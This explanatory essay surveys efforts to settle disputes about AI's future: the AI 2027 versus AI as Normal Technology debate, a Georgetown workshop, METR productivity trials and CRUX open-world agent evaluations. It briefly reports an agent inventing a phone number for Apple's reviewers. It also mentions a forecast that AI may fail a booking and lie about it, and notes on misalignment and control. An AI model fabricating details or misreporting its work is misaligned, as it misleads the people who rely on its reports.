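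A third possibility is that the result reflects how participants were recruited more than how either side reasoned. FRI looked for people below 1% and above 10%, put them into two groups and asked each group to represent a position. The foundation that funded the project also recommended or approved many of the concerned participants, some of whom worked on AI safety professionally. People chosen this way are the least likely to change their minds, however good the arguments are. Even in adversarial collaborations that produced new experimental results, only about a third of the scholars surveyed by Isch and colleagues reported that anyone's beliefs had changed. FRI's participants had no new results to react to, only each other's reasoning and the news.

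### Do people without a settled view move more?

If recruitment was the main obstacle, people who have not yet chosen a side should be easier to move. Deliberative polls offer some support for this outside AI. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced reading material, have them talk in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again. According to *DeliberationBench* (2026), a paper on how chatbots influence their users' views, average opinions often change substantially, and people with opposed politics can move closer together on complex policy questions.

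*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) is a small study that surveyed the audience of a book event at Harvard. Nate Soares, who is the president of MIRI and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who works on science education at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised objections he had collected from colleagues. The audience asked questions at the end. Before and after the event, attendees chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, assuming that nobody did much to restrain the companies developing it.

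Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The mean, calculated from the middle of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people went up, six went down and 54 stayed in the same range. The changes depended strongly on how much people said they already knew about the arguments.

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Went up | Went down | Average change (points) |
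|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

(One more person had heard nothing about the subject.) People who knew less shifted their views more, and a correlation this strong would be very unlikely to arise by chance. The apparent reversal among experts comes from only two people out of ten, and Kestin and Soares call the evidence for it weak. The experts also described themselves as such only after the event, when the talk might have changed their idea of how much they knew.

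The study can't show that the newcomers' new estimates were better. They heard one speaker argue for one side, and someone hearing the case for a view for the first time often moves towards it, whether it is right or wrong. The people with little prior knowledge also became more confident, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, after about an hour. Kestin and Soares take the overall link between changed estimates and greater confidence as a sign that people had really updated their beliefs, but a persuasive speaker with a bad argument could produce the same pattern. Some attendees may have felt they should report a higher risk after such a talk, although the survey was anonymous. Soares was also measuring the effect of his own speech, and nobody checked whether that effect lasted.

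The audience had chosen to attend an event about a book with an alarming title, so it was no more representative than FRI's two groups. Kestin and Soares adapted their question from a 2023 survey, in which 1,321 AI researchers gave a median answer of 5%. That question had no deadline and included severe disempowerment as well as extinction, so the figure isn't directly comparable with FRI's. Still, 5% lies between the 1% and 10% limits FRI used for recruitment, so neither FRI group was meant to include people with that view.

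## Why did organisations with opposed forecasts find so little to disagree about in the near term?

The Forecasting Research Institute's two groups stayed far apart about 2100, and hardly any question about the years before 2030 seemed likely to bring them closer. In July 2025, some better-known opponents looked for strong disagreements with each other about the next few years and were surprised to find none, although they had very different views of what would come later.

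### Two forecasts from April 2025

On one side was the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) in April. The team predicts that superhuman AI will change the world more over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution did, and presents this as a story about an invented company, OpenBrain. Until the end of 2026, the story mostly extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. OpenBrain uses its own models for AI research. In early 2026, its algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast as they would without this help, and in January 2027, three times as fast. During 2027, its AIs go from doing most of a research engineer's job to outperforming all humans at everything. The team thought this last stage could plausibly go up to five times slower or faster.

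The title *AI 2027* made the forecast look more definite than it was. The team considered 2027 the single most likely year, but the most likely year can still have a probability far below 50%. When the scenario came out, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for "strong AGI" (AI that can do virtually everything top humans can, faster and more cheaply) was 2028, and Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen both had 2031. In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team started writing. He accepts that every added detail makes a story less likely to come true, but thinks working through one version in full is still worthwhile.

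Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published their essay *AI as Normal Technology* with the Knight First Amendment Institute two weeks later, by coincidence. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" too, so they are not calling AI unimportant. They argue that inventing an AI method, building products with it and reorganising work around those products are separate steps, each with its own limits on how fast it can happen. Electricity had little visible effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners first had to redesign their factories. AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades, because mistakes on real roads are dangerous. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but only for 0.5–3.5% of working hours.

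Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they consider the median outcome and give no probabilities. They predict, without giving dates, that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The AI Futures Project complained that it couldn't get them to commit to any timeline, and guessed from their comparison of AI with industrialisation and electrification that they were thinking of 50 to 100 years.

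In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor answered in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, that detailed scenarios for 2035 or 2045 make sense only within the other side's worldview. They think people and institutions could still choose between radically different futures. They also expect slow change even if AI's abilities keep improving quickly, so a disappointing new model should not count as evidence for their view, nor a breakthrough as evidence against it. If so, most of the AI news that people argue over is irrelevant to whether Narayanan and Kapoor are right.

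### A closed workshop at Georgetown

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes a closed-door workshop that CSET held over a day and a half in July 2025. It was about using AI to do AI research, the step that sets off the rapid change in "AI 2027". The participants came from leading AI companies, government, universities and non-profits, and included Larsen, Kapoor, the AI security researcher Nicholas Carlini, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, and a former office director at DARPA, the US military's research agency.

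The participants agreed on much about the present. AI companies were already using their best models to build better ones. One researcher said that on well-chosen tasks a model could do in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. An employee of an AI company had used internal tools to produce about a thousand practice environments for training future models. The participants also broadly agreed that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems build ever better AI systems at increasing speed, was possible and worth preparing for.

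*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) reports that some participants spent the event looking for near-term questions on which they strongly disagreed, and failed to find any. But the workshop's participants could not agree on what to expect in the longer run either. The Cognitive Revolution podcast *Approaching the AI Event Horizon?*, on which Helen Toner discussed the workshop report, introduces it as the record of a failed attempt to reach any consensus about the effects of automated AI research.

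### Four models of automated research

People at the workshop often talked past each other because they were imagining automation differently. Toner and colleagues set out four models.

In the "explosion" model, AI does a growing share of the research, each improvement speeds up the next, and any remaining obstacles are soon overcome. The boost to productivity goes from perhaps 20% to tenfold and eventually a thousandfold, while human involvement drops towards zero. The "fizzle" model starts the same way, but the extra research doesn't produce enough progress to keep the process going. Suppose each improvement takes twice as much research as the one before. If each one also makes research three times as fast, successive improvements take 12 months, 8 months and about 5 months. If each makes research only 1.5 times as fast, they take 12, 16 and about 21 months. During the first year, nobody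 could tell from the pace of progress which model applied.

The third model uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science about systems with several bottlenecks. If AI does a share p of the work and does it s times as fast as people, the whole project speeds up by

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Take a research project that would take people 100 days, and an AI that works ten times as fast as they do.

| Share of the work AI can do | Length of the project | Overall speed-up |
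|---|---|---|
| 20% | 82 days | 1.2 times |
| 50% | 55 days | 1.8 times |
| 80% | 28 days | 3.6 times |
| 95% | 14.5 days | 6.9 times |
| 100% | 10 days | 10 times |

If AI can write code and run experiments but can't choose research directions, its share of the work might stop at 80%. Even an infinitely fast AI would then leave 20 days of human work in a 100-day project, so research could never go more than five times as fast.

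In the "expanding pie" model, automation creates new work for people. Once the coding in this project takes 8 days instead of 80, the researchers might run many more experiments and need 10 extra days to decide which results to trust. The project would take 38 days instead of 28. Progress could still be very fast, but people would remain central to it.

Someone who sees AI doing half the work can't tell from that alone whether its share will stop at 80% or reach 100%. In "AI 2027", AI speeds up research by a factor of 1.5 in early 2026 and 3 in January 2027. Both are below the 3.6 that this example allows if AI's share stops at 80%. Research could therefore go as fast as in the scenario until the start of 2027 and then level off.

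### How each side can explain away the evidence

Toner and colleagues conclude that new data may not settle the dispute, because each side has a reason to expect progress to return eventually to its own forecast. In 2025, for example, the most advanced models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expects slow progress can take this as evidence that the models lack general intelligence, while someone who expects fast progress can blame the software that connects the model to the computer and predict that performance will jump once developers fix it.

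The same thing happens with evidence on the other side. If AI does a growing share of research tasks, one person sees a process that will speed itself up, while another says those tasks are unusually easy to describe and check, so rapid progress on them only means reaching the next obstacle sooner.

Any of these explanations could be true, and each could become a forecast. Someone who blames the software could predict how well models will use a computer within a year of getting better software. Someone who thinks AI has been doing only the easy tasks could name some hard ones in advance. Without such commitments, both can explain away every result, as Kahneman and Treisman did.

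Participants also disagreed about how capable an AI that could do all AI research would be in other fields. Some found it obvious that it would be good at most other things, while others thought it would need large amounts of data from each new field. The answer depends partly on "sample efficiency", which is how little data a system needs to learn a new task. It also depends on how often researchers have to wait for the result of one experiment before they can design the next. Simulations and automated laboratories could shorten the wait in some fields, but nobody knew in how many. If the need for data and experiments persists, large effects elsewhere will come some time after AI companies are automated, which would give governments time to react.

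The two sides disagree about how fast people are adopting AI now. The AI Futures Project cited a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and argued that individuals were adopting AI without waiting for their institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter cited an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. Both figures may be right, since the surveys used different questions and probably different samples. If the two sides can't agree on what to measure now, they will have trouble agreeing on whether a forecast about adoption has come true.

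### What the joint essay said

Carlini then got the two sides to write down what they agreed on. He drafted an essay based on conversations at the workshop, at a conference called the Curve and elsewhere. Kapoor, Narayanan, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen revised it until it represented their views. Asterisk, an online magazine, published it on 12 November 2025. Its main predictions for the years up to 2029 were as follows.

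| Shared prediction | Date | How firmly they put it |
|---|---|---|
| AI matches or beats experts on most existing benchmarks | "the next few years" | They "all believe" it |
| A single AI system does so on every capability benchmark in the reports on GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 | 2027 or 2028 | "possible" |
| AI still can't reliably book a flight on an ordinary website | End of 2029 | None would be "that surprised" |
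| Strong AGI has not arrived | Before 2029 | "probably" |
| The world looks basically as it did in 2025, and people still do most jobs | Early 2029 | "probably" |
| AI can't independently discover new science | Early 2029 | "will not" |

The flight example is about reliability. A human travel agent might choose an inconvenient departure time but wouldn't send you to London if you asked for Paris. The six thought that in 2029 an AI might still get lost on a website, fail to book anything and then lie about it.

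They agreed on several policies too. They wanted AI companies to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to test systems during and after training, whistleblowers to have stronger protection, and governments to hire people who understand AI. They thought nobody should give current AI systems control over critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centres. They also thought people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, meaning that it may pursue goals its developers didn't want. They favoured the spread of AI through the economy, and thought a secret intelligence explosion inside a company could be catastrophic.

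The remaining disagreements were mostly about what would happen after the near term. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen expected developers to fix AI's basic unreliability within ten years and perhaps within five. Narayanan and Kapoor thought it would take much longer, and that people would still outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. They did not think a company could build strong AGI in a laboratory, because the AI would have to learn from the real world, which would limit the pace. All six accepted that benchmark scores exaggerate how useful AI is, but the AI Futures Project thought the exaggeration was smaller, and treated some tests of research skill as important evidence of how soon AI could automate AI research. It also thought that methods of controlling AI without aligning it would fail once AI became superhuman, while Narayanan and Kapoor trusted these methods more.

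### Theories that agree until late

The two sides' theories have similar implications for the period before strong AGI, which helps explain their near-term agreement. Kokotajlo's team at the AI Futures Project accepts that when AI automates one part of research, another part becomes the bottleneck, and that companies adopt AI gradually as it becomes reliable enough. So until AI comes close to replacing researchers entirely, both sides use something like Amdahl's law. After that point, the AI Futures Project expects the last bottlenecks to disappear, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect those outside the laboratory to remain.

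Evidence of bottlenecks today therefore doesn't favour either theory. Waiting for clearer evidence is also dangerous. Toner and colleagues warn of a "major strategic surprise", in which research speeds up enormously inside AI companies while outsiders see little until the resulting systems are already in use. If governments could learn who was right only from such a surprise, they would learn it too late to prepare.

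However, the two sides probably disagreed about the near term more than they noticed. They "all" expected that strong AGI would not arrive before 2029, but the AI Futures Project agreed "only barely". Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2030, Larsen's to 2033 and Lifland's to 2035. Someone with a median of 2030 might well give strong AGI a 40% chance of arriving before 2029. Suppose that Narayanan and Kapoor would have said 2% (they gave no number). Both answers count as "probably not", but if strong AGI arrived before 2029, the Bayes factor would be 20 in the AI Futures Project's favour (0.40 / 0.02). If it didn't, the factor would be about 1.6 in favour of Narayanan and Kapoor (0.98 / 0.60).

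The workshop focused on finding strongly held disagreements, and a 40% chance is not a strongly held belief. FRI's method, which starts by asking everyone for probabilities, would have picked up this kind of difference. METR and FRI found such a difference in their pilot study when they asked about a threefold acceleration before 2029.

The joint essay also gives one clear condition that would refute a side. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that their view will have failed or stopped being useful if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within the next decade, which the AI Futures Project thought more likely than not. The outcome should therefore favour one side by late 2035, provided the two sides can agree on whether strong AGI exists. That may be difficult, since Narayanan and Kapoor have argued that people won't necessarily know whether someone has built AGI, even afterwards.

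### Is the agreement useful?

A government probably doesn't need to know who is right about 2035 to decide what to do now. A rule that AI companies must report safety incidents, for example, makes sense on either view. Before the joint essay came out, Narayanan and Kapoor had argued in their newsletter that common ground on policy matters more than shared beliefs. They thought even the easy measures would be hard to achieve, and that without them there was little hope for more radical ones. The AI Futures Project had already described the two as "maybe 75% allies and only 25% opponents". One reader of the essay was glad that nobody could now use the experts' disagreement as an excuse for abandoning caution.

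However, the agreement covers the measures that require the least compromise from either side. Narayanan and Kapoor want policymakers to reject nonproliferation, which means limiting who can have powerful AI, because they think such limits make society less resilient. The AI Futures Project expects hard choices between preventing catastrophe and other goals, and wants governments to consider, when making them, that AI may be the greatest challenge humanity has ever faced. A joint list of sensible precautions gives little guidance on such choices.

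The essay is much weaker as a set of forecasts, because "possible" fits almost any probability. The six said that one AI system might beat experts on every benchmark in the three reports by 2028, and they would not be wrong whether or not one does. "None of us would be that surprised" has the same problem. The prediction that AI will not independently discover new science by early 2029 is firmer, but they didn't say how much human help would disqualify a discovery.

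The essay's purpose was to find statements that six people could sign, which naturally leads to vague wording. But the six could have agreed on the questions and printed their probabilities side by side, as they did with the three medians for strong AGI. That would have shown policymakers the same common ground and given everyone else forecasts to score.

Readers may also mistake the joint essay for a compromise between the two views. Two months earlier, Narayanan and Kapoor had warned against combining them. They see each view as a coherent account of how technology changes society, so taking parts from both risks inconsistency. They added that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong. The joint essay is consistent with this, because neither side changed its theory to sign it. Readers can still be unsure which theory is right, for example giving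 one a 70% chance and the other 30%, and prepare for both without believing a blend of them.

The same post gives another reason why cruxes were hard to find. Scott Alexander, who helped to write "AI 2027", treats recursive self-improvement as a crux. Narayanan and Kapoor barely discussed it, because they don't think an AI can overcome obstacles in the outside world by improving its own design. In a footnote, however, they admit that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. It is therefore useful to ask about, even though their argument doesn't depend on it.

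### Which measurements could separate the two sides early?

The workshop's participants suggested and ranked many possible indicators of how far AI has automated AI research. Toner and colleagues list 14 of them and mark which seem especially easy to collect now and which would be especially valuable.

| Indicator | Easy to collect | Especially valuable |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take people a long time | Yes | Yes |
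| "Messy" tasks, with vague goals and much context | | Yes |
| Learning new facts and skills on the job | | Yes |
| Benchmarks for software and hardware engineering | Yes | |
| Benchmarks for running experiments | Yes | |
| Benchmarks for coming up with research ideas | | |
| Benchmarks for research strategy and leadership | | |
| How AI companies divide their research spending | | |
| Whom AI companies hire and lay off | | |
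| Size and difficulty of the tasks they delegate to AI | | Yes |
| Which tasks AI research consists of | | |
| Gap between companies' internal and public models | Yes | |
| Speed of AI research progress | Yes | Yes |
| Researchers' own impressions | Yes | Yes |

The easiest measurements are often the least helpful for settling this dispute. Both sides expect AI to do very well on engineering benchmarks, so high scores would do little to show who is right. The speed of research matters more, but if Amdahl's law is the right model, it will rise for a while before it levels off. In the example where AI speeds up 80% of the work, only an overall speed-up of more than five times would rule out the limit.

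Predictions about messy tasks and learning on the job look more likely to reveal disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to need separate experience in each industry, and sometimes in each organisation, because people never write down much of what they know. The AI Futures Project sees no reason why AI's sample efficiency should stop at the human level. If an AI could join an unfamiliar company and do a complicated job well after a few weeks, that would be strong evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's theory, even if few companies had yet adopted it. Several more years of rising benchmark scores with little improvement on such tasks would be some evidence against the AI Futures Project's view. METR and FRI's survey includes a question about month-long projects, which bears on the same disagreement.

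The changing list of tasks in AI research may be the best test of the expanding pie, though Toner and colleagues did not single it out. If researchers keep finding new work that AI can't do, people may stay central for a long time. If the list of human tasks shrinks every year and no new tasks are added, the explosion model becomes more plausible. To tell which side is right, researchers would have to record the list now, because otherwise people could later disagree about which tasks were new.

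AI companies hold much of this information, mostly decide for themselves what to publish, and may choose figures that attract investors. Outsiders can create some of the evidence by giving AI systems long, messy tasks and observing the results. Narayanan and Kapoor planned to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents, into an early warning system for abilities that could transform industries. The six who signed the joint essay said they were still working together on ways to tell the two futures apart. The later CRUX evaluations approached this problem by experiment.

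## Can an experiment settle what argument does not?

An experiment, unlike the Forecasting Research Institute's projects, gives both sides a new result to react to, and they can agree beforehand on how to interpret it. The best-documented recent attempt to settle a dispute this way comes from neuroscience, where supporters of two theories of consciousness had collected evidence for years without testing the theories directly against each other.

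### Two theories of consciousness

According to integrated information theory, consciousness is the ability of a network of neurons to influence itself. Its supporters, including Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch, think the relevant network is probably at the back of the brain. Supporters of global neuronal workspace theory, such as Stanislas Dehaene, think people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely. They expect a burst of activity called "ignition", especially in the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead.

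The Cogitate Consortium brought both groups together with researchers who supported neither theory. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, including Dehaene, Koch and Tononi, published the plan in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (2023). Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues reported the results in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (*Nature*, 2025).

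The consortium showed 256 people pictures of faces, objects, letters and invented symbols, each for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. It recorded brain activity with scanners (fMRI) in 120 of them, with sensors outside the head (MEG) in 102, and with electrodes inside the skull in the other 34, who were epilepsy patients. Participants had to watch for particular pictures, but much of the analysis used pictures irrelevant to the task, so that the recordings would reflect seeing rather than deciding.

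Both sides first agreed on three predictions and on what would count as a pass or a failure. The neutral researchers then collected and analysed all the data. They used a third of the fMRI and MEG data to refine their methods and tested the predictions on the rest, which left 73 people in the fMRI analysis and 65 in the MEG analysis.

| Question | Integrated information theory | Result | Global workspace theory | Result |
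|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where can researchers detect what someone sees? | At the back of the brain, and adding prefrontal data won't help | Passed | Also in the prefrontal cortex | Passed for the type of picture, mostly failed for its orientation |
| What happens while a picture stays on the screen? | Activity at the back lasts as long as the picture | Passed | The prefrontal cortex ignites when the picture appears and again when it disappears | No second ignition |
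| Which areas synchronise? | Areas at the back, for as long as the picture lasts | Failed | Prefrontal and visual areas, briefly | Failed on the agreed measure, partly passed on another |

For the first prediction, the researchers trained a program to identify what a person was looking at from their brain activity. With data from the implanted electrodes, it could tell faces from objects more than 95% of the time using the back of the brain and about 70% of the time using the prefrontal cortex. Guessing would give 50%. Using the back of the brain, it could also tell which way a face was pointing. Using the prefrontal cortex, it could do this only with MEG data, where its accuracy was 35% compared with 33% for guessing, and the signal may have leaked from elsewhere.

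For the second, none of the 655 prefrontal electrodes recorded the expected pair of bursts. At the back of the brain, 25 of 657 electrodes recorded activity that lasted as long as the picture. That was enough to pass, because the criteria required the pattern for only one feature of the pictures. Information about a face's orientation faded after half a second, although people could still see it.

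### What did the failures oblige anyone to give up?

The missing synchrony is the most direct problem for integrated information theory, which ties the content of experience to the connections in the network as well as to its activity. The most direct problem for workspace theory is the missing second burst. A person's experience changes when a picture disappears, so the workspace should have registered the change somehow.

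The design ruled out some of the usual excuses. Supporters of workspace theory can't easily blame insensitive equipment, because the electrodes detected the picture's disappearance in visual areas and its appearance in the prefrontal cortex. Supporters of integrated information theory have a better excuse, because only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas where they expected synchrony, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex.

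Even a clear failure did not require anyone to abandon a theory. Each theory has a mathematical or computational core and a claim about which parts of the brain implement that core, and the experiment tested only the claim about the brain. Ferrante and colleagues accept that theorists could change this claim and keep the core. For instance, supporters of the workspace theory could decide that the prefrontal cortex broadcasts what kind of thing a person sees but not every detail.

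Some of these ways of discounting a failed prediction were available from the start. For example, the two sides had agreed that the first prediction was not critical for integrated information theory, because the theory is about information available to the network itself, not to an outside observer. Kahneman and Treisman, by contrast, thought of their explanations only after seeing the results. The Cogitate plan improved on this by letting readers see in advance which failures would matter most to each side.

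The consortium gave no verdict and invited readers to weigh the evidence themselves. Both sides added their own interpretations to the *Nature* paper. According to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a later paper on how researchers measure consciousness, workspace supporters have also published their own reading of the data. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes new tests on monkeys and mice. Its authors include Koch, Tononi and the workspace theorist Lionel Naccache.

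The consortium could not add up the results partly because its criteria were pass or fail, not probabilities. If workspace supporters had given the second burst a 90% chance and their opponents had given it 20%, its absence would have produced a Bayes factor of 8 in the opponents' favour (0.8 / 0.1). A reader could then have combined this with similar figures for the other predictions. Ferrante and colleagues call for a formal way to combine results that differ in importance and reliability.

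### A narrower dispute, with help from AI

A much smaller question produced more agreement. Barbara Mellers, who arbitrated between Hertwig and Kahneman in 2001, later worked with two groups of researchers who had argued in the journal *PNAS* about "minority salience". This is the tendency to overestimate how many of the faces in a display belong to a minority. The researchers disagreed about whether people would overestimate more if that minority was also a minority where they lived.

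In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (June 2026), Mellers, Yuan and colleagues described how they used large language models to prepare the test. The models extracted and organised each side's claims from the published debate, which helped the researchers identify the central disagreements. The models also proposed initial designs for experiments. The researchers refined these into two experiments, which they registered in advance.

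The experiments varied both the ethnicity of the minority faces in a display and the ethnic make-up of the participants' communities, which separates two explanations that are otherwise hard to tell apart. If people overestimate a group only because it is rare in the display, the error should be the same wherever they live. If their surroundings also matter, the same display should produce a larger error among people who live where that group is a minority.

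People overestimated the minority's size in general, and by more when it was also a minority in their community. The two camps moved closer in their confidence in the main hypotheses after seeing the results. Most adversarial collaborations report less agreement than this, but the AI may have had little to do with it, since the question was narrow enough for one pattern of results to answer it within a single project. Mellers and her colleagues did not compare their method with adversarial collaboration without AI, so nobody knows whether the models improved the designs or only saved time.

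They also suggest that an AI can act as an impartial observer and make the process seem fairer. That claim would be harder to make in a dispute about AI itself, because the companies that make the best models have a large financial interest in the outcome.

### Do AI tools make programmers faster?

Both sides of the AI debate care about how much AI speeds up programming, because AI companies could use the extra speed to build better AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial that METR ran that year to test this. METR paid sixteen experienced programmers $150 an hour to complete 246 tasks on large open-source projects that they had worked on for an average of five years.

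Each developer first listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and predicted how long each one would take with and without AI. The researchers then used a simulated coin flip to decide whether the developer could use AI for each task. Because the developers had defined the tasks before the coin flip, they could not choose easier ones for AI. When they were allowed AI, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, but they could work without AI if they didn't expect it to help.

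METR also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result from a detailed description of the trial. It paid them up to $50 each, or $100 in about a third of cases, and reduced the payment by the square of their error. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that this rule did not always reward people for stating what they believed, because payments could not fall below zero.

For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the average forecasts and the result were as follows.

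| | Time with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 62 minutes |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 76 minutes |
| Developers' own estimate afterwards | 80 minutes |
| Measured result | 119 minutes |

The developers were 19% slower with AI, but still believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. The size of the slowdown is quite uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%, but even the lower end is far from the three groups' forecasts. The developers misjudged the effect of AI even though they could predict fairly well which tasks would take longer, with a correlation of about 0.6 between their predicted and actual times.

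Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers expected too much from AI, knew their projects very well and worked on large, complicated code. The AI was unreliable and lacked unwritten knowledge about the projects. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output. The slowdown might not appear in a small new project or in code that the programmer doesn't know.

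The trial was more useful for correcting a shared belief than for choosing between rival ones. All three groups had expected AI to save time, so the result counted against them all. The developers were the least wrong, but nobody had said beforehand what a slowdown would imply about the future of AI. Someone who expects rapid progress can reply that these were the tools of early 2025 and that, according to the paper, later ones may well speed up the same kind of work. The developers' misjudgement of their own speed is harder to explain away, and anyone who relies on programmers' impressions of AI now has to explain why those impressions should be trusted.

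### Why METR could not simply repeat the trial

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones working on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero change.

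METR doesn't trust these figures either, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks assigned by coin flip to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder. Developers who ran several AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) often worked on something else while they waited, and found it difficult to say how long each task had taken.

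The missing tasks can distort the result. Suppose a developer's tasks would all take equally long without AI, and that AI halves the time needed for half of them and makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 25%. If the developer holds back from the trial half of the tasks that AI speeds up, only a third of the remaining tasks benefit, and the measured saving is about 17%.

METR therefore thinks AI probably speeds up developers more than its new figures suggest, and more than it did in early 2025. But it calls the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. It is considering shorter trials with higher pay, fixed tasks that developers can't select, and trials in which each developer uses AI for everything or for nothing. This last design would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but even more might refuse to take part.

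The problem will probably get worse as AI improves, since a trial of this kind needs people who are willing to work without it. METR has meanwhile gone back to asking people for their impressions. Between February and April 2026 it surveyed 349 technical workers, including programmers, researchers and managers. METR (2026) found that the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI, but the median estimate of how much more valuable their work had become was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. Speed can increase more than value because, for example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive chart in an hour instead of a week, although the project hardly needed one.

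METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group in the survey. They may have learned from the 2025 trial to distrust their impressions, or they may have overcorrected. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could see the public work of two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated.

The survey also contains a forecast. On one question, the median respondent estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026, and expected this to reach 2.5 times by March 2027. METR hopes to ask the same people again, which would show whether their impressions change as they expect, but not whether the impressions are correct.

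### Open-world evaluations

CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations) instead gives an AI agent a long, messy job in the real world. Kapoor and Narayanan launched it in April 2026 with 15 other researchers from universities, companies, government and non-profits. The launch paper, *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues), argues that benchmarks can overstate or understate what an AI can do. If a task is precise enough for a computer to mark, developers can also train an AI to do it, so an AI with a high score may not do as well at ordinary work. An agent may also score low only because a website asked it to prove it was human.

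An open-world evaluation usually has five features. The agent works in a real setting, on a task that would take a person days or weeks. The researchers set only one task or a few, and they may help if the agent gets stuck on something unrelated to the ability they are testing. They judge its work mainly by reading detailed records of what it did, instead of calculating an average score.

In the first test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The researchers cared more about the forms, the privacy policy and Apple's review than about the code. The agent built and submitted a breathing-exercise app in 45 minutes for about $25. Apple took ten days to approve it, and the agent checked for news every five minutes, which raised the total cost to about $1,000. Partway through, the agent cut the cost of checking from $35 an hour to $3.

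It made two errors. It couldn't find login details that the researchers had already given it, so one of them had to help. It also invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers instead of asking for a real one, and nobody noticed until later. The finished app worked, apart from a sound switch that did nothing. The researchers warned Apple a month before they published, because spammers might soon submit thousands of apps this way.

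One success shows that something is possible but not how often it would work, and Kapoor and colleagues say that such tests are unsuitable for comparing the accuracy of different agents. Their dispute with the AI Futures Project is partly about reliability. In their joint essay, for example, the two sides agreed that AI might still be unable to book flights reliably in 2029. A single app, built with occasional human help, provides little evidence about reliability. The launch paper also reports no forecasts made before the test, so readers can't tell whether the result should have surprised anyone.

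### Can an agent do AI research?

The second CRUX test examined the automation of AI research, which is central to the dispute, and this time the researchers did collect forecasts. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) introduced a "shadow evaluation" in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the main questions from two unpublished papers that researchers, including some of their coauthors, had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and had an agent write its own paper on each question. The agent could not look up the answers, and researchers who had spent months on the original papers graded its work.

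One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about detecting when a model that makes predictions from tables is given an unfamiliar kind of data. For each paper, the agent (Claude Opus 4.8) had six days, $3,000 for running the model, further credit for experiments, and full internet access.

The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Their initial ideas also resembled those of the original authors, but the agents gave up on the ambitious ones after small, weak tests. The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five hours. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

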